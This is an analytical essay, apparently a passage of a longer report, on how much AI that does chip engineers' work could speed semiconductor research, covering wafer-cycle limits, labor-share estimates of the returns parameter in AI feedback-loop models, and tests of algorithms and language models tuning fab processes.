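Suppose a team needs six months for each learning cycle. Engineers spend two months planning the experiment and studying the results, and the fab takes four months to process the wafers, about as long as a 2nm wafer usually takes. Each cycle costs $20 million, with $8.2 million going to labor and $11.8 million to everything else, the same split as at TSMC. The team has $40 million a year. The table shows what changes if AI does the engineers' work instantly and for free.

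| | With engineers | With free, instant AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a cycle | 6 months | 4 months |
| Cycles per year that time allows | 2 | 3 |
| Cost of a cycle | $20 million | $11.8 million |
| Cycles per year that the budget allows | 2 | 3.4 |

The team could afford 1.69 times as many cycles but would have time for only 1.5 times as many, which would leave $4.6 million unspent each year. It could use that money to process more wafers in each cycle, but it would still have to wait four months for the results.

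The limits on time and money are partly linked, because the team could also pay the fab to process its wafers sooner. If the fab finished two weeks faster, the team would have time for nearly 3.4 cycles a year, though it couldn't quite afford that many after paying for priority.

When the fab works faster, money limits the number of cycles instead of time. Suppose the fab needs only one month, the engineers still need two, and each cycle costs $10 million with the same division between labor and other costs. The team completes four cycles a year for $40 million. AI that did the engineers' work instantly would cut the cycle from three months to one, leaving time for 12 cycles a year, but the same budget would pay for only 6.8. The gain is again a factor of 1.69.

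Running experiments in parallel avoids the wait only if they don't depend on each other. A team can test ten etcher settings in one batch but must see the results before choosing the next ten. If a new process took eight six-month cycles in a row, free and instant engineers would shorten its development from four years to two years and eight months. More wafers per cycle would shorten it further only if the team learned enough from each cycle to skip some of the later ones.

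Davidson considers a similar limit for AI research, where some experiments also have to follow one another. He doubts that it matters much, since it would imply that expanding research beyond a certain size is pointless, and no science has reached that size. Chip development seems more exposed to this limit than AI research, because a single run through the fab takes months.

### Faster research and total progress

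These ceilings limit how much research a company can do in a year, not how far the technology can eventually go. At 1.69 times the present rate, ten years of work takes a little under six. After 20 years, the company has done as much research as it would have done in almost 34 years at the present rate.

Progress won't necessarily be 1.69 times as great. Benjamin Jones notes that chip improvements have become harder to find as the technology has advanced, so a sudden increase in research speeds up progress most at the start. How much each increase in research improves chips depends on the returns parameter r, which is separate from the labor share.

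Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1 and the other inputs stay the same, research effort has a ceiling that AI can't raise by supplying more labor, even if it keeps improving itself. But those other inputs rarely stay the same for long. TSMC's research spending on everything except pay grew by a factor of 2.2 between 2019 and 2025. If prices hadn't changed, that increase would have raised the limit on how much research TSMC could do in a year, even with unlimited engineers, by the same factor.

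## How models of AI-driven chip progress use the labor share

Better chips can run more AI systems, which can help develop the next chips. Models of this loop use the labor share to estimate how much each improvement would contribute to the next. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on the returns parameter, r.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) defines r as the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much to it as 100 people.

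Suppose AI does all chip research, and chips that are twice as good can run twice as many AI engineers for the same money. If research so far totals a million years of work, doubling that total takes another million, and doubling it again takes two million. With an r of 1, the first doubling makes chips twice as good, which doubles the workforce, so the second doubling takes just as long. With an r of 2, chips become four times as good, the workforce quadruples, and the second doubling takes half as long. With an r of 0.5, the workforce grows by only 41%, and the second doubling takes 41% longer. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before.

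Chips would therefore keep improving with an r below 1, but more and more slowly. An r above 1 can't last, because every technology eventually approaches physical limits. Davidson and his coauthors compare this to the human population, which took 1,100 years to double from 200 million but only 40 years to double from 3.2 billion. More people meant more ideas for growing food, so each doubling came sooner than the last, until growth slowed.

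### The 60% assumption

For chip research, Davidson and colleagues start with an r of about 5, from a 2023 report by Davidson. This figure measures how much computing a dollar buys, including savings on electricity, and it counts all research inputs together. Since AI would supply only the thinking, they assume, without citing a source, that human cognitive labor makes up 60% of the inputs, and they multiply 5 by 0.6 to get 3.

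They then make three adjustments:

- Better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, so a doubling of chip technology should be worth about two doublings of the workforce. This raises r to about 6.
- Returns fall as researchers use up the easier ideas, which brings r down to perhaps 4.
- Some experts think that current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. The authors lower r again for this reason but give no number, and still consider it "comfortably above 1".

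A rough research note, published to get feedback, puts the probability that the chip technology loop would accelerate progress by itself at very roughly 65%, leaving aside regulation and other deliberate limits. Combining chip research with AI software research raises the probability to about 75%, because the r values of separate loops add up in the note's framework.

The table repeats their calculation with measured labor shares. The last column applies the same one-third cut they made in going from 6 to 4.

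| Labor share | First estimate of r | Counting more capable AI | After the cut for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (TSMC, 2025, without bonuses) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 38% (imec, 2025) | 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| 41% (TSMC, 2025) | 2.1 | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| 60% (assumed) | 3.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 66% (US chipmakers, 2021) | 3.3 | 6.6 | 4.4 |

All of these values are above 1. In the first column, r would fall below 1 only if the labor share were below 20%, and in the last column only if it were below 15%. The paper's conclusion therefore still holds with any of the measured shares in place of 60%, at least by the paper's own method.

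The 60% may also be close to the industry-wide average, which is the right comparison because chips have improved through design as well as manufacturing. American companies account for about 62% of the world's chip research spending. If labor makes up 64% of their spending and 41% of everyone else's, the world average is about 55%, and the first estimate of r is 2.8.

But labor in the model means cognitive labor, while the measured shares also include technicians and hands-on work. If desk work takes up 46% to 48% of US chipmakers' research budgets, the first estimate of r is 2.3 or 2.4. At chip machinery makers, where labor other than technicians takes up 33% to 41%, the estimate is between 1.7 and 2.1.

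An error in the starting value would matter just as much as an error in the share. If r for all inputs were 2.5 instead of 5, the first estimate for TSMC would be almost exactly 1. It's also hard to say how a lower r would change the 65%, because that figure is a judgment and the paper gives no formula linking it to r.

### Labor's falling weight

The note doesn't discuss an assumption behind multiplying r by the labor share. The calculation is exact only if the elasticity of substitution between labor and physical inputs, σ, is 1, because labor's weight then stays constant as labor grows. If σ is below 1 and the physical inputs stay fixed, that weight falls.

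With σ at 0.5, Amdahl's law applies. Labor makes up 41% of the effort in a TSMC project, so at first 1% more labor produces 0.41% more research. With an r of 5 for all inputs, increasing labor by 1% a year would then improve chips by about 2.1% a year.

Ten times as much labor cuts those 41 units to 4.1, which is only 6.5% of the new total, so another 1% of labor produces 0.065% more research. Multiplying 0.065 by 5 gives an r of about 0.3.

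The loop crosses the threshold when labor's weight falls to one fifth, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. The 59 units of other inputs then make up four fifths of the project, and labor makes up the other 14.75 units. The company reaches this point when it has 41/14.75, or about 2.8, times as much labor as it started with.

| Amount of labor | Labor's weight | r |
|---|---|---|
| Present amount | 41% | 2.1 |
| 2 times | 26% | 1.3 |
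| 2.8 times | 20% | 1.0 |
| 5 times | 12% | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 6.5% | 0.3 |
| 100 times | 0.7% | 0.03 |

A higher labor share delays the point at which r falls below 1 but doesn't prevent it. With the 60% share that Davidson and his coauthors assume, r falls below 1 after labor has grown sixfold. With the 66% share at US chipmakers, it does so after almost eightfold growth. Davidson and his coauthors also adjust for more capable AI and for ideas getting harder to find, which delays the point a little, from 2.8-fold to 3.9-fold labor growth for TSMC.

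The value of σ matters far more. For TSMC, r falls below 1 after labor has grown 1.3-fold if σ is 0.2, and about 60-fold if σ is 0.8. If σ is 1 or more, labor's weight never falls, so r doesn't fall for this reason.

Full automation could increase labor by much more than the amounts in the table. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI matches human experts at AI research, with running costs similar to today's, the computers of one leading AI company could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. US chipmakers had 93,000 research employees in 2021. If AI did the work of only a million such employees, labor would grow about elevenfold. With a labor share of 66%, r would be about 0.8 if σ is 0.5 and 2.6 if σ is 0.8.

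In the first case the loop would never accelerate, even though r is 3.3 today. Automation would cause one large jump in research, and adding more AI engineers after that would help little. An r measured while humans still do most of the work can therefore be a poor guide to what happens after AI takes over that work.

Chips would keep improving even after research reaches its ceiling of 1.69 times the present rate, because cumulative research would still grow by the same amount every year. If r for all inputs stays at 5, each doubling of cumulative research would bring five doublings of chip technology, but would take twice as long as the previous one.

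If wafers, tools and other inputs grew by 5% a year, research with practically unlimited labor would also grow by 5% a year, and chips would improve by about 25% a year. If these inputs grew as fast as labor, the full r of 5 would apply and the labor share would not affect the result.

### Models that let the inputs grow

Davidson's own 2023 model doesn't use a fixed labor share in this way. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has three production functions, one each for ordinary goods and services, hardware research, and software research. All three have a constant elasticity of substitution, like the formula behind the table above.

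The hardware research function combines capital, human labor and "effective compute", computing power adjusted for software quality. The level of automation sets how much of the work AI can do. In each time step, research output raises hardware efficiency, which changes how much computing is available in the next step. The human workforce follows a path set in advance, but capital grows through investment.

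Labor's weight can therefore change as the simulation runs. A measured labor share would help set the initial weights, and the elasticity would determine how fast they change. In the model, hardware research also competes with software research and ordinary production for the same capital and computing. A single value of r leaves out this competition.

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organization Epoch AI, represents investment in more detail. AI automates work throughout the economy, output rises, and an imaginary planner invests part of the extra output in chips, chip factories, data centers, and research on hardware and software. The planner chooses these investments to get the most value from consumption over time. Hardware research can therefore speed up because it gets more funding, even if AI replaces no chip engineers.

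Money buys wafers and tools as well as engineering, so this route avoids the problem of labor growing alone. But GATE includes adjustment costs, which make rapid investment in computing equipment and other capital more expensive. Users can also change the physical limit on chip efficiency. These features matter for chip research because a company can hire AI engineers much faster than it can build a cleanroom.

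*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two routes in a newer model. It has a technological loop, in which progress in one research field helps the others, and an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a "singularity" within six years. In growth models, this means that output heads toward infinity in a finite time, which physical limits would prevent in reality.

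The same paper finds that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. The calculation for TSMC, in which labor's weight falls, keeps the other 59% out of AI's reach forever. If AI and robots could instead take over part of that 59% each year, labor in the broad sense would keep a substantial weight. But that depends on how fast automation spreads, and Chan, Winter and their coauthors note that there are no data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate.

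The chip loop would still be slow, because better hardware usually has to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. Chan, Winter and their coauthors concentrate on software because a company can put a better AI system to work almost immediately. Historical data on three fields of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for software, lower than most of the first estimates for chips. A software loop could still run through many rounds before the first AI-designed chips arrived in large numbers.

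### The labor inside wafers, masks and tools

The most basic objection to using company accounts is that wafers, masks and tools are largely the product of human work. TSMC's 41% covers only the people on its own research payroll. When it buys a scanner, part of the price pays ASML's engineers and assembly workers and the people at ASML's suppliers. If AI and robots did all that work too, the physical inputs would no longer stay fixed.

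A low labor share also doesn't rule out labor as the bottleneck. If σ is 1, labor's share of spending stays the same however scarce engineers are. If a company can always buy more machines but can't find more people, each new machine adds less than the last, while the total cost of replacing worn-out machines keeps rising. Growth eventually stops for lack of people, even though labor's share hasn't changed.

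The network-adjusted capital share is one way to count the labor hidden in an organization's purchases. An ordinary capital share is calculated from one organization's spending. The adjusted version is calculated by tracing the organization's purchases back through the supply chain to find how much of the money ends up with the owners of machines and other capital, and how much ends up as pay. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to *What (and how far off) is self-replicating capital?*, a January 2026 essay by the economist Philip Trammell.

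Suppose a supplier spends $30 of every $100 it receives on pay and $50 on purchases from other companies, leaving $20 for the owners of its capital. If every company up the supply chain divides its money the same way, total pay is $30 + $15 + $7.50 + ..., or $60. The supplier's own pay is only 30% of its revenue, but the true labor share is 60% and the network-adjusted capital share is 40%.

If this held for everything TSMC's research budget buys, including the tools behind its depreciation, labor would account for 41% plus 60% of the other 59%, or 76% in total. The first estimate of r would then be 3.8. The proportions are invented, but TSMC's total labor share would reach 60% even if only a little under a third of its spending on physical inputs and services ended up as pay. That fraction seems modest, since labor receives more than half of all income in most rich countries. On this broad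 definition, the 60% assumption may well be too low.

But Davidson and his coauthors use a narrower definition. Their chip technology loop covers only cognitive research and design work. Making chips belongs to a separate chip production loop, which needs robots that can build and run factories. They think this second loop is even more likely to accelerate progress by itself (roughly 80%), because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Most of the labor that goes into a wafer or a scanner belongs to the second loop, so including it in the first loop's r would mean assuming that the robots already exist.

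AI that can plan an experiment could start at TSMC as soon as the company trusts it. Automating the suppliers would take much longer, because it means automating lens polishing, machine assembly and chemical handling at many separate companies, some of which make parts that no one else can supply. People built the tools already in the fab years ago, so later automation can't make those tools cheaper. A supplier with no close competitor, such as ASML, could also keep its prices high after its costs fall and take the savings as profit.

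The wait might still be worthwhile, because much of the growth in a fully automated economy could come from production. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing economic models of advanced AI, conclude that automating production alone would greatly raise the growth rate, since machines could then build more machines. Automating research alone might not have that effect.

Economists can use input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate how fast an economy with free labor might grow. Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, an interview about one such calculation, reports that this economy could double roughly once a year. By comparison, TSMC's research spending on everything except pay took six years to grow by a factor of 2.2. If the supply of physical inputs to chip research could double anywhere near once a year, it would hardly be a fixed limit. But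 an average for the whole economy includes many goods that are far easier to make than lithography machines, so the inputs to chip research could take considerably longer to double.

Ordinary accounts will also become harder to interpret as automation proceeds. Chan, Padarath and their coauthors suggest tracking the share of AI companies' research spending that goes to computing, because a rise could be a sign of automation. An equivalent measure for TSMC would have shown its research becoming less automated between 2023 and 2025, but only because higher bonuses raised payroll's share of spending.

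The labor share can also understate how much engineering work matters. If a chip company replaced half its engineers with AI, their pay would no longer count as labor, and the cost of running the AI would appear under services or depreciation. To estimate r for AI research, Chan, Winter and their coauthors want companies to report separately what they spend on people, on computing for experiments, and on computing to run AI researchers. For chip companies, the equivalent would be spending on people, on physical experiments, and on computing to run AI that does engineers' work.

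## Whether automated engineers would need fewer experiments

The ceiling of 1.69 for TSMC holds only if each advance takes as many wafers and as much tool time as before. AI engineers might need less of both. If engineers were free, a project that now costs TSMC $100 would cost $59. If AI also halved the number of experiments, and all the remaining costs fell in proportion, the project would cost $29.50, and the same budget would pay for 3.39 times as many projects as now.

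If each project needs a fraction w of the experiments it needs now, the ceiling is 1/(w × (1 − s)), where s is the labor share. The table uses TSMC's labor share of 41%.

| Experiments per project | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| 69% more | 1.00 |
| 25% more | 1.36 |
| Same as now | 1.69 |
| 25% fewer | 2.26 |
| Half as many | 3.39 |

Running fewer experiments might not reduce all of the $59. If only consumables halved, the ceiling would be 2.15. If depreciation and repairs halved too, it would be 2.78.

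Using fewer wafers in each learning cycle wouldn't shorten the wait for the fab, though, unless AI also reduced the number of cycles.

### An etching contest

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest between engineers and algorithms at Lam Research, an American maker of etching and deposition machines. The players chose 11 settings, including pressure, power, gas flows and temperature, for a machine that uses plasma, an electrically charged gas, to etch a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. A simulator then returned six measurements and a cross-sectional picture of the hole.

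Each combination of settings, or recipe, cost a notional $1,000 for the wafer and measurements, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for running the machine. Engineers' pay didn't count, so the contest measured only how well the players economized on physical experiments.

Three of the engineers had more than seven years of experience, and three had less than one. The best senior engineer met the target for $105,000, or about 84 recipes in 21 batches at the engineers' average of four recipes per batch. Senior engineers spent roughly half as much as junior ones to make the same progress, so skill greatly reduced the number of wafers needed for this task.

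The algorithms used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. They started with 32 random recipes and with no information about etching. Only 13 of their 300 attempts beat the best engineer. Kanarik and colleagues normally stopped an attempt once it had cost $105,000, but they let one continue, and it took $739,000 to meet the target.

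The cheapest method was to have the best engineer start and an algorithm finish. The engineer passed on the results so far and a narrower range for the settings. With the best algorithm and the best-timed handover, the median cost was $52,000. The engineers had made rapid progress at first but struggled to get all six measurements right at once, perhaps because they almost always changed only one or two settings at a time, while the algorithms changed many. An early handover gave the algorithm too little data to work with, while a late one meant that money had already been spent on experiments that yielded little information.

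The combined method needed at most half as many recipes as the engineer alone. The algorithm ran one recipe per batch, at $2,000 each, while the engineer's recipes cost about $1,250 each. The $52,000 spent on the combined method therefore bought between 26 and 42 recipes, depending on when the engineer handed over to the algorithm, compared with the engineer's 84. But the number of batches may hardly have changed. If the engineer spent the first $20,000 on four batches, the remaining $32,000 paid for 16 more, for a total of 20 instead of 21. In that case, a fab that has to wait for each batch would save money but almost no time.

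The contest covered one manufacturing step, six engineers and one target. Kanarik and colleagues used a simulator partly because differences between real wafers, machines and measurements would have made the results hard to interpret, but engineers in a fab have to cope with those differences. The simulator reproduced real etching results only qualitatively. The target was a hole of the right shape, so the contest didn't test whether a chip with such holes would work.

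### Language models in the expert's place

The algorithms of 2023 needed an engineer because they had no knowledge of the process. Language models have some, and researchers have started using them in the engineer's role. *Expert-Guided Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Protein Design* (2026) tested this on protein recipes in 24 categories. After five trials, a language model working alone had the best recipe in 14 categories. After 20 trials, it had fallen behind in 20 of the 24. It worked better to have the language model choose which ingredients to vary and Bayesian optimization set the amounts. Much the same division of labor won Lam's contest.

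Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested two language models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, on a simulated machine for atomic layer deposition. This chipmaking process grows a film in very thin layers by exposing the wafer to two gases in turn. Growth stops once a gas has reacted with the whole surface, and engineers look for the shortest exposure that achieves this. The models needed an average of 10 to 15 experiments in most cases, about as many as human experts report in published work. An earlier optimization program had needed almost ten times as many, though it also had to choose how long to flush out each gas. In one test, a hint about the gas or the expected growth cut the average from 21 experiments to about 14.

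The models also made mistakes that a lab might have to correct with more wafers. When Yanguas-Gil simulated a process in which growth never fully stopped, o3 noticed in only 14 of 30 runs. In three of ten other runs, it recommended settings that it had never tried. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

A language model can also make changes that an ordinary optimizer can't. In the mask-correction experiment by Li and colleagues, Bayesian optimization reduced the average worst error only from 20.2 to 19.8 nanometers, because it could adjust only settings that someone had chosen in advance. The language model could write new rules for particular shapes, and it reached 10.5 nanometers with the same number of trials. It also kept notes on what it learned from each trial, including the failures. When Li and colleagues stopped it from updating those notes, the error on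 one layer was 8.1 nanometers instead of 5.4.

*Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) claims the largest saving. Its method found an etching recipe in five iterations, which the paper compares with at least 20 for Lam's combined method and 84 for a senior engineer. The comparison isn't fair, because Gu and colleagues used artificial data instead of Lam's simulator and didn't count the data they first needed to train a model of the machine. They also simulated the machine itself, because trials in a real fab cost too much.

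### Tests on real machines

In the closest comparison on real semiconductor wafers, using an algorithm did not save any wafers. Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, had an algorithm choose 11 settings for a laser that cuts finished wafers into chips, while a technician ran the machine and measured the results. On production wafers, this took about three weeks and four wafers. A process engineer would normally get two to four weeks and two or three wafers for the same job.

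The algorithm therefore replaced much of the engineer's work but used at least as many wafers. It found a process that cut wafers 8% faster than the engineer's. After an engineer refined the algorithm's settings, the gain was 34%. Four of the seven authors work for ASMPT, which makes dicing machines.

If all of TSMC's research needed four wafers where it now needs three, its ceiling would fall from 1.69 to 1.27. But dicing is probably not typical. It comes after the circuits are complete, and engineers can try many laser settings on different parts of one wafer, so they already use very few wafers.

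*Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes another test on a real machine, in which a language model wrote instructions for depositing thin layers of ruthenium and carbon. Using only the laboratory's records, which were incomplete and partly out of date, the model missed the intended layer spacing by 20%. One round of measurements reduced the error to 2.26%, and a second reduced it to 0.79%. The model needed only two rounds, but it couldn't have reached that accuracy from the records alone.

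Running fewer experiments is a saving only if the result is at least as good. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) compared an AI agent with a human-directed campaign on a chemical reaction. The agent's campaign ended after 23 experiments with a yield of 58.8%, while the human-directed one took 50 experiments and reached 70.9%. Only two of the agent's experiments produced nothing, compared with 27 of the human-directed ones, but the human-directed campaign had already reached a yield of 63.9% by the time it had spent as much on materials as the agent.

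### Replacing wafers with simulation

Virtual fabrication software simulates manufacturing steps in sequence and builds a three-dimensional model of the resulting structure. Companies call the model a digital twin when they keep updating it to match measurements from a particular process or machine.

Simulated experiments cost almost nothing. Lam's contest used an extended version of SEMulator3D, a virtual fabrication program from its subsidiary Coventor. Each simulated etch took less than ten minutes on 16 processor cores, which costs about 13 cents at five cents per core-hour, excluding the software license. Kanarik and colleagues simulated 35,000 random recipes, and about one met the target. That search would have cost less than $5,000 in computing, but at least $35 million on real wafers. If the simulator had matched a real machine perfectly, tuning this step would have required no wafers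 and little skill.

Engineers need feedback from test wafers to get accurate predictions from TCAD, the software that simulates manufacturing processes and the transistors they produce, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Automate And Speed Up TCAD Calibration*. In an example from Semiconductor Engineering's *Process Model Precision*, engineers ran 1,000 simulations to match a virtual model to the measured shape of real transistor fins. Once the match is good, Semiconductor Engineering explains, they can randomly vary many simulated steps at once and look for combinations that cause trouble. A fab could never afford to do this with wafers.

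The companies that sell these programs claim they save substantial time and wafers. Lam's Fabtex Yield Optimizer saves fabs "multiple weeks" in reaching their target yield, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Fabtex Yield Optimizer improves processes for high volume Manufacturing*. Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* promises "less wafer experimentation" for memory chips, and a talk abstract published by SEMICON Taiwan promises significantly less wafer testing. None of these vendor claims is specific enough to convert into wafers per result.

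Simulation is most valuable when it prevents a failed run through the whole process. Such a run costs millions of dollars, according to *Predicting Silicon Behavior Years before Test Wafers* (Melvin, 2026), published by the design-software company Synopsys. Lam's etching experiments cost far less, at a notional $1,000 per recipe. Computational lithography, the simulation used in mask correction, already prevents some failed runs by letting engineers fix printing errors before the mask is made.

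Machine-learned process control also reduces the need for wafers, by making them more alike. Software measures finished batches and adjusts the machines to keep later batches close to the target. Engineers then need fewer wafers to tell whether a change worked. The number needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the variation, so reducing the variation by 30% would cut that number by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). But fabs have used such methods for more than 25 years, according to Holt's 2025 chip industry presentation, *The Evolution of AI Applications for Process Control*. Today's research budgets therefore already include much of the saving.

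### What only real wafers show

The number of possible interactions between steps grows much faster than the number of steps. In older processes, at 40nm and above, a batch of wafers typically went through 200 to 500 steps, according to *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems*. Newer processes can have 1,000 to 2,000 closely linked steps. A process with 200 steps has 19,900 pairs of steps, and one with 2,000 has almost two million. Most pairs hardly affect each other, but engineers can't always tell in advance which ones do.

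An engineer who builds AI models for a Samsung fab in the United States has explained in an online post why wafers are hard to replace. A change to step 50 might cause defects at step 350, and existing models don't fully capture such effects. The fab's sensors may also fail to record the signal that would explain a defect, in which case analysis can't find it. Engineers also can't simulate a type of defect they don't yet know about. The engineer expects AI to greatly speed up defect analysis and the search for better settings, but still expects fabs to run wafers, study the failures and run more.

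In the same post, the engineer estimates that AI able to do all desk work at ten times human speed would raise the growth rate of chip production by only 20% to 30% over the next two or three years, for example from 7% a year to between 8.4% and 9.1%. The engineer admits that this is a guess. It is also about production, which depends heavily on how quickly companies can build fabs and lithography machines, so it can't be used to estimate how much faster research would go.

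Finding rare defects requires testing many chips, however good the analysis. To have a 95% chance of seeing a defect that affects one chip in a million, engineers have to test about three million chips. If a wafer holds 600 chips, that means 5,000 wafers, or five days of production at 1,000 wafers a day. AI could reduce this number only by finding a warning sign that is more common than the defect itself, such as a slightly misshapen wire.

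Reliability tests take a fixed time. Companies commonly run chips at high temperature and voltage for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to find out whether they will last for years. More heat or voltage would give results sooner, but too much causes failures that would never happen in normal use. AI engineers could work on other things during the test, but if the chips failed, the engineers would have to change the process and repeat the test.

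A rough calculation suggests that tuning single steps, the task in Lam's contest, is a fairly small part of process research. Tuning 1,000 steps from scratch at $105,000 each would cost $105 million, which is 18% to 29% of the 2017 estimate for developing a whole process ($360 million to $600 million). Halving the tuning experiments would then save 9% to 15% of the total cost. If TSMC's spending on everything except pay fell by that much per project, its ceiling would rise from 1.69 to between 1.9 and 2.0. Tuning's true share could be higher or lower, because engineers reuse many old recipes but have to tune difficult steps several times. To raise the ceiling to 3.39, AI would almost certainly have to reduce the number of full runs as well.

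### Whether cheaper analysis would use more wafers

If engineers' time were free, some experiments that are too expensive today would become worthwhile. Suppose an experiment costs $1,000 in wafers and tool time and $700 in engineers' time, which is close to TSMC's split. A company should run it only if it expects the result to be worth more than $1,700. Without the cost of engineers' time, the company would also run experiments worth between $1,000 and $1,700. It would gain from each of them, but it would learn less from them on average than from the experiments it already runs, so it would use more wafers per result.

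AI engineers could also propose far more ideas than a fab can test. If tool time is scarce, a thousand reasonable proposals are little better than a hundred unless the AI can tell which ones are worth testing. Poor choices can be expensive, as in Lam's contest, where algorithms working alone usually cost more than the best engineer.

Even if AI halved the experiments in each project, total demand for wafers would probably grow. At the ceiling, TSMC would run 3.39 times as many projects with half as many wafers each, so it would use 69% more wafers than today. If it couldn't get any more wafers or tool time, it could run only twice as many projects, and part of the money saved on engineers would go unspent.
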